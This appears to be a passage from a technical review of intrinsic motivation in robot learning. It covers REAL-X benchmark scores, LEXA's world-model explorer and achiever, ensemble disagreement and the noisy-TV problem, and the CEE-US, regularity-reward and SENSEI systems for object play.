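With camera images, the abstractor first removes everything that stays the same from picture to picture, on the assumption that what the robot can change is what matters. It then trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each picture into a few numbers (here seven) from which it can approximately redraw the picture. Planning needs these numbers to be far apart when the cube's positions are far apart. For positions 1 to 20 cm apart, which covers most useful pushes, the two distances had a rank correlation of 0.94.

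The final version adds an intrinsic motivation. After 500 random actions, the robot trains a network to predict whether an action will visibly change the scene, and it retrains the network after every 500 further actions. Before each action, it generates up to 1,000 candidates at random and carries out the first one that the network predicts will change the scene. Unlike the novelty, surprise and competence signals described earlier, this motivation responds to change of any kind, so a robot could satisfy it by repeatedly pushing the cube back and forth over the same few centimetres.

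### What REAL-X could do afterwards

The table gives average scores with one object, the cube. The figure after each ± is the standard error over 30 repetitions.

| What the robot receives and controls | Random actions in the trials | REAL-X, random exploration | REAL-X with intrinsic motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object position, ready-made push | 0.021 ± 0.002 | 0.216 ± 0.004 | not tested |
| Camera images, ready-made push | 0.021 ± 0.002 | 0.222 ± 0.005 | 0.234 ± 0.007 |
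| Camera images, direct joint control | 0.038 ± 0.002 | 0.139 ± 0.007 | 0.149 ± 0.006 |

Replacing exact coordinates with camera images cost nothing measurable. Taking away the ready-made push cost more than a third of the score.

The ready-made push can't reach the shelf, which helps explain its low score of 0.222. If the 25 goals that involve the shelf scored close to zero, the table goals averaged about 0.44, the score a robot would get if it always left the cube about 6 cm from its target. With direct joint control, the robot did less well on the table but could reach the shelf. It found ways to knock the cube off the shelf but no way to put it there.

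Given what happened in 2019, some of this score may be credit for standing still, and the table has no row for a robot that does nothing. The other numbers give a rough upper limit on that credit. A trial has time for ten pushes. If each random push has a one in six chance of moving the cube, the cube stays where it started in about a sixth of the trials, so random pushing should earn at least a sixth of the standing-still score. Random pushing earned 0.021, so standing still can't be worth much more than 0.13. REAL-X scores well above that with the ready-made push, but its 0.139 with direct joint control may not be much better than a motionless arm would score.

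The gain from intrinsic motivation is much less certain than the gain over random actions. With the ready-made push, the gain from intrinsic motivation is 0.012. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.005^2 + 0.007^2}$, or about 0.0086, so the gain is 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. With direct joint control, the gain of 0.010 is 1.1 standard errors. Cartoni and colleagues call the performance "only marginally higher" and report no significance test for it. Both gains are positive, which is mild evidence of a real effect. A gain of 0.012 would reach two standard errors with about 60 repetitions instead of 30.

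The intrinsic motivation did make the robot touch things more often. By the end of the phase, about half of its actions moved the cube, compared with one in six for random exploration. In one run it collected 4,269 useful pushes instead of 2,435. But the additional pushes did little to help the planner. When Cartoni and colleagues varied the length of the intrinsic phase, the basic system gained most of its score in the first 2,000 actions, which take less than three hours, and levelled off at about 8,000, so the rest of the day added little. They conclude that the robot needed different actions, such as more precise pushes or ways to lift the cube onto the shelf. Its intrinsic motivation could not direct it towards those actions.

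They still see a use for the method on physical robots, where time is scarce. A robot that finds effective actions up to three times faster could stop exploring much earlier, even if it ended up no better.

The version that uses images did poorly with two objects, scoring 0.095 out of a possible 2, against 0.060 for random actions. Adding an object multiplies the number of possible arrangements, and one object can knock into another, so the same push has less regular effects. Cartoni and colleagues did not investigate which problem lowered the score more. This is probably the paper's most discouraging result for kitchen robots, since kitchens rarely contain only one object.

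### Little use since 2021

A third edition ran from August 2021 to June 2022. ICDL, a conference on development and learning, promised prizes for the top three teams in its announcement, *REAL Competition*, but the announcement lists no winners. Cartoni and colleagues published REAL-X in a journal in December 2023. Two years later, its repository record showed four citations in the Scopus database.

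One likely reason is the difficulty of the test. Another is that most reinforcement learning programs are written to start and control the simulated world themselves, while the REAL software controls the world and calls the learner one step at a time. Cartoni and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to test another group's system, which sets itself goals in the form of images. They describe adapting such programs as cumbersome. As a result, their comparisons are between versions of their own architecture, and the benchmark has not yet been used much for its intended purpose of comparing rival approaches.

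### Other ways to score free exploration

REAL tests *zero-shot* goal reaching, in which the robot attempts an assigned task with no further training on it. The rules permit learning during a trial, but 50 seconds is too short for it to help much. Zero-shot goal reaching is close to what an owner wants from a robot. It is also a strict test, because one weak component can hide the quality of all the others. For example, a robot with an excellent world model scores nothing if it can't work out what the picture shows.

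The format of the request also limits which tasks can be set and which robots can take the test. A picture can specify where the cups should go, but specifying that the robot should walk fast or keep a pot stirred takes something like a reward function. Cartoni and colleagues discuss a 2020 system by Sekar and others that explores, learns a world model, and later trains itself for a new task entirely inside that model, without new experience. Someone has to give it the reward function, so it couldn't enter REAL without changes.

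*Fine-tuning* is a less strict test. After the intrinsic phase, the robot receives a reward for the new task and has a limited amount of further practice. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) built the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (*URLB*) on this principle, with twelve control tasks for three kinds of simulated body, including a walker and a quadruped. The eight leading methods they tested made progress but did not solve the benchmark.

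*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) soon reported near-optimal performance on the version of that benchmark where the learner sees only images. The learner there can use the reward to correct itself, whereas in REAL it must already know what to do. The sharp contrast with results on REAL therefore doesn't mean that one field moved faster than the other.

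The weakness of fine-tuning is that the final score mixes what the robot learned on its own with what it learned afterwards. Suppose one robot masters drawers after 100 rewarded attempts, and another, which had no free practice, needs 1,000. If the test allows 1,000 attempts, both end up with the same score. The free practice saved 900 attempts, but only a shorter test or a comparison of the learning curves would reveal it. The score also doesn't show which part of the learning carried over. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* found that the critic, the network that estimates how much reward will follow, did not transfer easily to new tasks if it had learned from intrinsic rewards. This makes sense, since it had learned to value things that the new task doesn't reward.

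*State coverage* can be measured without assigned tasks. Researchers count how many different situations the robot reached, as Forestier and colleagues did with their grid of object positions. This is easy to measure and shows whether a robot explores. But a robot that knocks a cup into a hundred different places may be unable to put it back in any of them. The result also depends on what researchers count as a different situation. If the grid includes arm positions, a robot can score well by waving its arm in new ways. In the REAL-X run described above, intrinsic motivation raised the number of useful pushes by about 75%, which would look like a clear success on a measure of activity, but the average score on assigned tasks rose by only about 5%.

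A fourth possibility is to measure *transfer to other robots*, meaning how much the data or world model from one robot helps another with a different arm. This would separate knowledge about objects from habits that only suit one body. For example, a cup tips over when any robot pushes it near the rim, but the joint angles for the push are useful only to an arm of the same shape. A robot that did poorly on this test could still be useful to an owner who has only one robot, and a good result might only mean that the two arms were very similar.

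REAL uses the same robot, table and objects in both phases, so it does not test this kind of transfer. A milder test of transfer keeps the same body but changes its surroundings. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* ran such a test on a second benchmark and found that practice without rewards still helped when the images looked different and the environment was perturbed, though it adds that real-world deployment would need further precautions.

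## LEXA, a learner that practises inside a world model

The robots described so far practised only by moving. Forestier's torso needed five seconds for each attempt, and REAL-X could plan only with pushes it had already carried out. A robot with a good world model can also practise without moving, by trying an action in the model and continuing from the predicted result.

*Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) introduced LEXA, short for Latent Explorer Achiever, which trains two policies inside one world model. The explorer seeks out situations the model cannot yet predict, and the achiever learns to reproduce images the robot has already recorded. In the extrinsic phase, a person supplies a picture of the arrangement they want, and the achiever attempts it zero-shot. Neither phase requires a person to write a reward function.

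### From camera image to imagined practice

LEXA stores the robot's camera images and actions in a *replay buffer* and trains the world model on them. The model has four main parts. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers. A second network combines this list with the previous model state and the last action to produce the current *model state*, a compact summary of the situation. A dynamics network predicts the next model state from the current one and an action, before the next image arrives. A decoder redraws the camera image from the model state. Training makes the redrawn images more accurate and brings the dynamics network's predictions closer to the states that the second network infers once it has the image.

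One part of the model's state carries memory from step to step, so the model can keep track of a cup while the arm hides it. The other part is random, so the model can represent outcomes it can't predict exactly. Together they form one summary of the whole scene, whereas some later world models represent each object separately.

After training, the dynamics network can run without the camera. LEXA takes a state from the buffer, a policy picks an action, the network predicts the next state, and the policy picks again. This sequence is called an *imagined rollout*. Because LEXA does not have to generate images, it can run thousands of rollouts in parallel. It trains both policies on them with Dreamer, an existing algorithm that also learns to estimate how much reward would follow after a rollout ends.

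A policy that works only in an inaccurate world model is no use in a kitchen. If the model's training data includes no open drawers, its predictions about them are unreliable, and so are any skills the robot learns by practising on those predictions. The explorer collects the missing data.

### Ensemble disagreement

To find out where the model is guessing, LEXA trains an *ensemble*, a set of small networks that all predict the next model state. They start from different random weights. Training pulls their predictions together wherever the buffer holds plenty of data, but on unfamiliar situations the predictions remain scattered. The explorer's reward is the size of this scatter:

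$$r^e_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{Var}_k\left[ f(s_t, \theta_k) \right]_n$$

Here $f(s_t, \theta_k)$ is the prediction of network $k$, with weights $\theta_k$, from the model state $s_t$. The formula takes the variance across the networks' predictions for each of the $N$ numbers in the predicted state, then averages these variances.

Suppose three networks predict how far the drawer will be open after a pull, and their predictions are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The mean is 0.5 and the squared deviations from it are 0.16, 0 and 0.16, so the variance is 0.32 / 3, or about 0.107. After the robot has pulled the drawer many times, all three networks predict 0.5. The variance is then zero, so the explorer gets no reward for pulling the drawer again.

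This signal comes from Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*. They adapted it from active learning, where a program asks people to label the examples on which several classifiers disagree most. Its main advantage over surprise, or prediction error, is that the robot can compute it from predictions alone, before acting and observing the real outcome. The explorer can therefore search imagined rollouts for a sequence of actions that leads somewhere unfamiliar.

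Pathak and colleagues also tried disagreement on a physical arm with three objects in front of it. After 700 interactions, 67% of the arm's actions touched objects it had never seen, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a robot rewarded for prediction error. The last comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement, because the two curious robots also used different training methods. The robot using disagreement followed the reward's gradient directly to improve its policy, and in simulation that method alone made learning about ten times faster. The percentages also count only touches, which don't show that the arm could do anything useful with the objects.

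### Plan2Explore

LEXA's direct predecessor, Plan2Explore, combined disagreement with a world model learned from camera images. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, describe an explorer that works almost exactly like LEXA's. (They divide by one less than the number of networks when computing the variance, which turns 0.107 into 0.16 but leaves the ranking of situations unchanged.)

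Plan2Explore differs from LEXA after exploration. It has no achiever, so it uses each new task's reward function to score its stored experience, learns to predict those scores from the world model's states, and trains a new policy inside that model.

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks, using only 64-by-64-pixel images. On many of them it came close to a Dreamer agent that had received the task rewards throughout training. The best evidence that free exploration produces a reusable model comes from the experiment with the "cheetah", a simulated running body. A Dreamer agent that had collected its data while learning to run forward did about as badly as random exploration at running backward and at flipping in either direction. Plan2Explore did well on all four tasks with a single model.

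Looking ahead mattered too. A version that could plan only one step beyond the states it had recorded did worse than the full system.

### The noisy screen again

Disagreement is also a third answer to the television problem, after learning progress and the trick of predicting only what the robot's actions affect. Take one pixel of the noisy screen, which is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. If a network predicts $p$, its expected squared error is

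$$\tfrac{1}{2}p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2$$

This is smallest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25. With enough frames, every network in the ensemble therefore predicts 0.5, the average of the noise, and their disagreement is zero. Each network is still wrong by the same amount on every frame, so the surprise signal stays at 0.25.

Pathak and colleagues checked this with handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by another 0, and an image of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward based on prediction error stayed higher for the 1s however much data the learner had, while disagreement fell to almost zero for both digits. They also tested learners in a simulated maze containing a television with a remote control, a case where predicting only what the robot's actions affect doesn't help. The learner that used disagreement reached its target more successfully than one that used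 prediction error, but the two did about equally well without the television.

The protection takes time to work, however. After $n$ frames, each network has a rough estimate of the average, and the estimates differ by chance. Their variance is roughly $0.25/n$, which is 0.025 after ten frames and 0.0025 after a hundred. If the networks' disagreement about the drawer is 0.01, the robot goes to the television first. Hou, An and Du (2025) argue in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* that uncertainty-based rewards in general have this problem, because the learner escapes the noise only after wasting many early samples on it. Their alternative goes back to rewarding learning progress, and uses a second network to estimate the error the world model had before its latest update. They report faster convergence and wider exploration of a maze than with several rival methods, though they tested it on digits, mazes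 and video games rather than robots.

Uneven noise makes the delay worse. Suppose a flickering lamp has a variance of 0.01 and the screen has 0.25. After the same number of frames, the networks disagree 25 times as much about the screen, although there is nothing to learn from either. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns against a related mistake, using the total variance of the predictions, noise included, as the signal. That total stays high in noisy places even when the model has learned everything it can. Sekar and colleagues argue that their measure avoids this because it compares only the networks' average predictions. They are right in the long run, but a robot with one free Sunday may not see enough frames for the disagreement about noise to fade.

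The networks can also agree before they have learned to predict accurately. Pathak and colleagues give the example of an arm handling a bunch of keys. Where each key ends up is extremely hard to predict, though it isn't random. If all the networks predict the same blurred average, the robot moves on, even though a larger network or a better camera might have made the keys learnable. Moving on is often a sensible use of time, but the robot can't tell from zero disagreement whether its networks are right or all wrong in the same way.

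### How the explorer and achiever help each other

LEXA repeats a cycle. It trains the world model on the buffer and then trains both policies in imagination. Next it runs the explorer for an episode in the actual environment, which was itself a simulation in all the published tests. It then runs the achiever for an episode with a randomly chosen image from the buffer as the goal, and adds both recordings to the buffer.

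LEXA trains the achiever by drawing a goal image from the buffer, encoding it, and rewarding imagined rollouts for getting close to it. Many earlier goal-learning systems reused a failed attempt by treating its outcome as the goal. LEXA doesn't need to do this because it can generate as many imagined attempts at any goal as its computing time allows.

The explorer might first open a kitchen drawer because the ensemble's predictions about the handle disagree. The image of the open drawer enters the buffer and becomes a goal. The achiever practises reaching that goal in imagination, then tries it in the kitchen, where the gripper slips off the handle. The model had not predicted the slip, so training on the recording corrects the model and makes the next round of imagined practice more realistic. The better model also lets the explorer plan further ahead, perhaps as far as whatever is inside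 the drawer.

LEXA can use any image its camera has recorded as a goal, whereas robots with SAGG-RIAC practised in a goal space that an engineer had defined. But LEXA draws its goals at random and ignores learning progress, so an image the achiever has mastered gets as much practice as one it is just starting to reach. Imagined practice on the wrong goals wastes only computing time, but half of the robot's real episodes also go to random goals.

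Two later papers suggest that those episodes could have been put to better use. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) replaced the random goals with goals chosen as good starting points for further exploration. *Dr. Strategy* (2024) used a version of LEXA without the achiever's recordings because leaving them out raises the success rate, an observation it credits to the 2023 paper. The explorer clearly helps the achiever by finding goals for it, but the achiever seems to help the explorer less than the design suggests, at least when the goals are random.

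### Two ways to measure the distance to a goal

The achiever needs a number for how close it is to the goal image, and Mendonca and colleagues tried two. The simpler one is *cosine similarity*, which compares the present model state $s_t$ with the state $s_g$ inferred from the goal image:

$$r^g_t = \frac{s_t \cdot s_g}{\lVert s_t \rVert \, \lVert s_g \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, but large things in the image dominate the result. Suppose four of the numbers describe the arm and one describes a light switch, and the goal is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). A robot that copies the arm's pose but ignores the switch is at (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and scores 0.89. A robot that flips the switch but has its arm partly out of place is at (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and scores only 0.77. The achiever therefore learns to match the arm's pose in the goal image without flipping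 the switch.

*Temporal distance* is the number of steps it takes to get from one image to the other. LEXA trains a network to predict this distance, as a fraction of the longest distance it can represent, from pairs of moments in the achiever's imagined rollouts. If that maximum is 15 steps, the robot that still has to reach the switch might be 12 steps away, for a reward of −0.8. The one that only has to adjust its arm might be 3 steps away, so it now gets the higher reward, −0.2.

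But LEXA has to learn this distance from scratch, and the estimates depend on how skilled the achiever is. A clumsy achiever takes 12 steps where 3 would do, so the network overestimates the distance. Its estimates are also poor for pairs of images that never occur in the same rollout. LEXA corrects for this by adding pairs from different recordings, all labelled with the maximum distance. Some of these labels must be wrong, since two recordings can pass through nearly the same arrangement. All goals beyond the maximum also look equally far away, so the reward gives little guidance until the robot happens to get closer.

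### What LEXA could do in 2021

Mendonca and colleagues tested LEXA in four simulated environments. In the first two, a walker and a quadruped each had to copy 12 body poses, such as lying down or balancing. The third, RoboBins, had a robot arm, two bins and two blocks. Its 8 goals ranged from reaching to moving both blocks, and every block had to end up within 10 cm of its target position. The fourth, RoboKitchen, had a robot arm in front of a kettle, a microwave, a burner, a light switch and two cabinets. Some of its 12 goals involved two objects, and the robot also failed if it disturbed anything else.

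The four rival systems explored and learned to reach goals in different ways. DDL also learned a temporal distance, but only from real experience, and had no separate explorer. DIAYN used skill discovery and then predicted which skill would produce the goal image. GCSL imitated actions that had previously led to a given image. SkewFit set itself rare goals without a world model. The table gives the percentage of test goals that each system reached.

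| System | Kitchen | RoboBins | Quadruped | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDL | 0.0 | 35.4 | 22.5 | 40.0 |
| DIAYN | 0.0 | 13.7 | 13.8 | 0.3 |
| GCSL | 0.0 | 7.9 | 15.8 | 1.1 |
| SkewFit | 0.2 | 15.8 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| LEXA, temporal distance | 37.5 | 69.4 | 31.4 | 36.7 |
| LEXA, cosine similarity | 6.0 | 45.8 | 56.1 | 73.1 |

In the kitchen, LEXA made progress on four of the six single-object tasks and sometimes completed combinations, such as moving the kettle and opening a cabinet. The other systems achieved almost nothing there. Exploration wasn't the only reason, because DIAYN and GCSL still scored zero when Mendonca and colleagues gave them the same explorer as LEXA. Collecting good data and learning to reach goals from it are evidently separate problems, and LEXA's lead came from partly solving both.

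The choice of distance matters almost as much as the choice of system. The two versions of LEXA have nearly equal averages over the four environments, 44% for temporal distance and 45% for cosine similarity, but each does much worse than the other in at least one environment. A designer who knows that the tasks will involve objects can choose temporal distance in advance, but that choice relies on information about the tasks before they are assigned.

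In RoboBins, LEXA didn't discover the more interesting tasks when its separate explorer was removed. Leaving out the pairs of images from different recordings slowed learning, and training the distance on real instead of imagined experience slightly lowered success.

Mendonca and colleagues tested LEXA on seven of Plan2Explore's control tasks, using goal images in place of reward functions. LEXA scored higher than Plan2Explore on four tasks and slightly lower on three. The comparison is weak because they ran LEXA only once per task and stopped training early, presumably using the test scores to decide when to stop.

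LEXA's 69% in RoboBins also can't be fairly compared with REAL-X's modest scores, because LEXA learned in 150-step episodes that each began from a fresh arrangement, while the objects in REAL stayed wherever the robot had pushed them. Training took two to five days on one graphics processor. Mendonca and colleagues left physical robots to future work, which led to a successor called ALAN. They also noted that people would rather state a goal in words than supply a photograph of it.

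### World-model learners in 2025 and 2026

LEXA is still in use. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025) uses it as the base for a robot whose exploration takes its user's wishes into account. But LEXA's results are five years old, and both world models and intrinsic motivations have changed since. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, tried 24 intrinsic motivations in the same learner. That learner was built on DreamerV3, a newer version of the algorithm behind LEXA. As with Plan2Explore, it received tasks as rewards, which did not influence its exploration or its world model.

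The first test used 25 simulated control tasks, in which the learner received readings of its body's state instead of images. After a million steps of free exploration, many methods matched a learner trained on the task rewards. Disagreement was among the best methods. On tasks of this kind, learning before the task is known now reduces final performance little or not at all.

Craftax, a game in which the player gathers materials and crafts tools, was much harder. After exploring for five million steps using only images, the best method reached 51% of the score of a learner trained on the game's rewards. Simple prediction error did very well. Keller and colleagues suggest that Craftax is hard because its achievements build on one another, so the learner must remember what it has collected and plan over long sequences.

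Practice with the task's rewards then helped a great deal. The strongest method, Never Give Up, rewards states that are new both within the current episode and over the learner's whole lifetime. After 500,000 further steps with rewards, it scored 15.8, against 5.9 for a learner that started from nothing, which would have needed about 3.1 million steps to reach the same score. This saved 2.6 million steps, but the free exploration beforehand had taken five million, so for one task it required more steps overall. If each new task saved as much, the total would be lower from the second task onward.

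More imagined practice did not always help. In Craftax, training the task policy for longer in a frozen world model eventually made it worse at learning from real experience afterward. Keller and colleagues think the policy became specialized in familiar situations that the model predicted well, and so had more to unlearn. But on the simulated walker, longer imagined practice improved both the starting score and later learning.

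Refinements to disagreement have not clearly improved results either. *CIG* (2026) computes disagreement over a whole imagined rollout, so that a second visit to the same gap in the model is rewarded less than the first, and adds a term for noise. Keller and colleagues measured gains over learning from scratch, as a share of a fully trained learner's score. Across nine settings in which the learner adapted to a task, the average gain was 10.7% for CIG, 19.8% for plain disagreement and 17.7% for simple prediction error. The small gap between disagreement and prediction error probably understates the advantage of disagreement in a home, because simulated bodies and simple games lack sources of unpredictable noise such as televisions.

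Keller and colleagues also ran tests in LEXA's kitchen, again in simulation. After the learner had explored for a million steps in a setting built around the kettle task, they tested it on the other objects. One method, the novelty score based on a frozen random network, opened the microwave every time. Only one of the 24 methods succeeded with the bottom burner, in 20% of attempts, and none opened the hinged cabinet.

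## Free play with objects in simulation

LEXA's world model compresses a whole scene into one list of numbers, so its explorer is rewarded as much for an unfamiliar arm pose as for an unfamiliar cup. The cup matters more for most household jobs, but an arm that moves at random seldom touches one. A research group in Tübingen, based largely at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has built several simulated robots to study which interactions with objects are worth having.

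### A world model made of objects

*Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius, 2022) introduced a system called CEE-US. The main test uses a robot arm with a gripper and four blocks on a large flat surface. The robot receives each block's position, orientation and velocity, so it doesn't have to find the blocks in an image.

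The world model is a *graph neural network*, which treats each block as a separate item and considers the blocks in pairs. It predicts how the state $s_i$ of block $i$ will change in two steps:

$$e_{ij} = g_{\text{edge}}(s_i, s_j, c)$$

$$\Delta s_i = g_{\text{node}}\left(s_i,\; c,\; \text{mean}_{j \neq i}\, e_{ij}\right)$$

Here $c$ contains the robot's state and its next action. The first network, $g_{\text{edge}}$, computes how block $j$ affects block $i$, for example by blocking its path. The second, $g_{\text{node}}$, combines the average of these effects with the robot's action and predicts how block $i$ will move.

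The graph model uses the same two networks for every block, so if the robot learns from one block that a push from the left moves it right, the model immediately applies this to the other three. An ordinary network takes all the readings as one long list, with separate inputs for each block, so it must learn the same thing again for each one. The graph model also accepts five or six blocks after practice with four, because a new block only adds more pairs.

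CEE-US trains five of these models and explores by ensemble disagreement, as LEXA does, but it has no trained explorer or achiever. A planner chooses each action by trial and error inside the models. It generates 128 random sequences of 30 actions, keeps the ten with the most total disagreement, and generates new sequences similar to those. After three rounds, the robot carries out the first action of the plan and plans again. In the extrinsic phase, a person supplies a reward function for the assigned task, and the planner maximises that instead of disagreement, without further training of the models.

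### Six and a half hours of play

Free play lasted 600,000 steps, which Sancaktar and colleagues put at about 6.5 hours of robot time. The robot was regularly moving a block after about 11 minutes and lifting blocks after about 40. With three older curiosity methods, which trained a policy instead of planning, the robot still rarely touched a block at the end.

The 6.5 hours of play consisted of 6,000 episodes, each lasting 100 steps, or about four seconds. Simulated episodes normally start from a fresh arrangement, so with a physical robot, someone would have to put the blocks back after each episode, and the 6.5 hours do not include that work.

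The table gives zero-shot success rates with four blocks. The comparison system used the same planner and curiosity signal but with ordinary networks. A tower attempt counts as a success only if every block is in place. For the other tasks, the score is the share of blocks the robot handled correctly.

| Assigned task | CEE-US | Ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|
| Move blocks to given positions | 0.97 | 0.83 |
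| Flip blocks | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Throw blocks to targets out of reach | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Build two towers of two | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Build one tower of four | 0.02 | 0 |

With six blocks, CEE-US still moved 96% of them to their target positions, although it had never played with more than four. In a simpler two-dimensional world, where a ball pushes objects around, its advantage was mostly faster learning. After 100 rounds of training, CEE-US had a success rate of 0.70 and the ordinary networks had 0.08, but after 250 rounds they were nearly equal, at 0.91 and 0.90. Representing objects separately is evidently most valuable when practice time is short or the physics is complicated.

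The data CEE-US collected was also more useful for training other policies. Sancaktar and colleagues used each method's data, without any new practice, to train policies to move one block to a given place. Policies trained on CEE-US's data succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 18% for data from ordinary networks and 7% for two of the older methods.

CEE-US was weakest at stacking blocks. It stacked two in 91% of attempts but three in only 27%, even though the task's hand-written reward function drew the gripper towards the next block. If adding the third block were as easy as adding the second, it would have stacked three in about 83% of attempts (0.91 × 0.91).

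### Why disagreement makes a mess

What the robot practised may partly explain the problem with towers. The networks might disagree by 20 cm about where a flicked block will stop, but they all predict that a block set gently on top of another will stay there. A robot that plans for disagreement therefore flicks the block. Once a tower is standing, knocking it over brings more reward than leaving it alone.

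With unlimited data and large enough networks, the predictions for flicks would also converge. But a flicked block's path depends on tiny differences in how the gripper touches it, so the networks' predictions keep differing long after they have learned what happens to a block at rest. *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play* (Sancaktar, Piater and Martius, 2023) describes the resulting behavior as a preference for chaotic dynamics, such as throwing, flipping and poking. This preference leaves the robot with little experience of the balance and alignment that stacking requires.

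A flicked block follows rules the robot could learn, unlike the noisy television. The objection is that learning these rules takes up a large share of the practice time and helps with few of the tasks people are likely to assign.

### A reward for tidiness

Their remedy is a second reward for arrangements in which the same spatial relations recur. For each pair of blocks, the robot records how far apart they are from left to right and from front to back, ignores the direction, and rounds both numbers. The reward is the negative of the *entropy* of this list, a standard measure of how varied it is:

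$$r_{\text{reg}} = \sum_{x} p(x) \ln p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of pairs with the offset $x$. The table works this out for three blocks, with positions in centimetres.

| Arrangement | Positions | Offsets of the three pairs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row | (0, 0), (10, 0), (20, 0) | (10, 0), (10, 0), (20, 0) | −0.64 |
| Scattered | (0, 0), (10, 30), (40, 20) | (10, 30), (40, 20), (30, 10) | −1.10 |
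| Tower | all at (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) | 0 |

In the row, two of the three offsets are the same, so the reward is ⅔ ln ⅔ + ⅓ ln ⅓, or −0.64. In the scattered arrangement, all three differ, so the reward is ln ⅓, or −1.10. In the tower, all three are the same, so the reward is 0, the highest possible.

The tower scores highest because the formula ignores height. If the robot also recorded height, a tower would score the same as a row. Sancaktar and colleagues acknowledge that omitting height encodes the direction of gravity in the formula and favours vertical arrangements, and that a designer has to choose which object properties count.

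On its own, the tidiness reward gives a robot no reason to learn anything new. Once the robot had made a row of blocks, it often spent the rest of the episode touching nothing so as not to spoil it. The full system therefore adds disagreement with a weight of 0.1:

$$r = r_{\text{reg}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{dis}}$$

The next table compares success rates after free play with six blocks. The last column shows the same planner's results with the true simulator instead of a learned model, which gives a rough upper limit.

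| Assigned task | Disagreement (CEE-US) | Tidiness | Both | True simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of three | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Two towers of two | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Pyramid of five | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Pyramid of six | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Move six blocks | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Throw four blocks | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| Flip four blocks | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

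(CEE-US scores differently here than in 2022 partly because it practised with six blocks instead of four.)

The planner builds a tower of three almost every time when its predictions are perfect, so the failures come mainly from the learned models. Play that includes more towers produces better models of towers. Planning further ahead also mattered, since a version that used disagreement but planned only one step ahead never built the tower.

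These gains are large, but unsurprising given the choice of tests. The combined system did best at building towers and pyramids, and a tower is the best possible arrangement under the tidiness formula. On throwing, the success rate fell from 0.49 to 0.32. The formula assumes that people will ask for orderly things, so it helps to the extent that they do.

Some evidence suggests that the guess is reasonable. Sancaktar and colleagues cite studies in which five-year-olds arrange blocks in aligned, balanced and symmetrical ways. The researchers also applied the formula to the joints of a simulated walker and quadruped, and the resulting poses overlapped heavily with the test goals LEXA's designers had picked.

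The formula can also lead a robot to copy existing order. When a three-block pyramid stood out of reach, a robot that planned with the true simulator built a matching one from its own blocks in 73% of 15 attempts. A kitchen robot might similarly continue a row of cups that its owner had started.

### SENSEI, which learns what looks interesting

A formula for tidiness covers blocks and perhaps cups, but it has little to do with drawers or light switches, and nobody could write a formula for everything that might be worth doing in a kitchen. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) replaced the formula with judgements from GPT-4, used as a vision-language model, which is a program that is trained on large amounts of text and images and can answer questions about pictures.

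SENSEI first explores with Plan2Explore, the disagreement-based system described earlier, to collect images. GPT-4 then compares them two at a time and picks the more interesting of each pair. From these choices SENSEI trains a small network to give any single image an interest score. In the standard version of this method, the chance that image A beats image B depends on the difference between their scores:

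$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

If GPT-4 nearly always prefers an open drawer to an arm in mid-air, training increases the difference between their scores. A difference of 2 corresponds to preferring the higher-scoring one 88% of the time.

The robot then explores again from the beginning, and GPT-4 plays no further part. The world model learns to predict the interest score along with everything else, so the robot can estimate how interesting an imagined situation would be. Its reward combines predicted interest with disagreement:

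$$r = \alpha\, \hat{r}_{\text{int}} + \beta\, r_{\text{dis}}$$

The weights depend on the situation. In the main robot experiment, $\alpha$ was 1 and $\beta$ was 0 when the predicted interest was below roughly the top quarter of recent values. Above that threshold, $\alpha$ was 0.1 and $\beta$ was 1.

If the threshold is 0.6, an arm in mid-air with an interest score of 0.2 gets a reward of 0.2, however unfamiliar its pose. A hand on the drawer handle, with an interest score of 0.8 and a disagreement of 0.5, gets 0.08 + 0.5 = 0.58. The robot therefore goes to the drawer and tries unfamiliar things there. Once the networks have learned how the drawer behaves and disagreement falls to zero, the robot gets only 0.08 for staying.

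### Desks, dungeons and keys

The robot test used Robodesk, a simulated arm at a desk with buttons, a drawer, a sliding cabinet, two blocks, a ball and a bin. Over a million steps of exploration, SENSEI interacted with most of the objects more than Plan2Explore, which mostly stretched the arm in various directions. A third method, which rewards novelty, mostly moved the arm around the middle of the desk and hit the buttons there. The results are averages over only three runs, and they measure activity, which in REAL-X rose much faster than success on assigned tasks.

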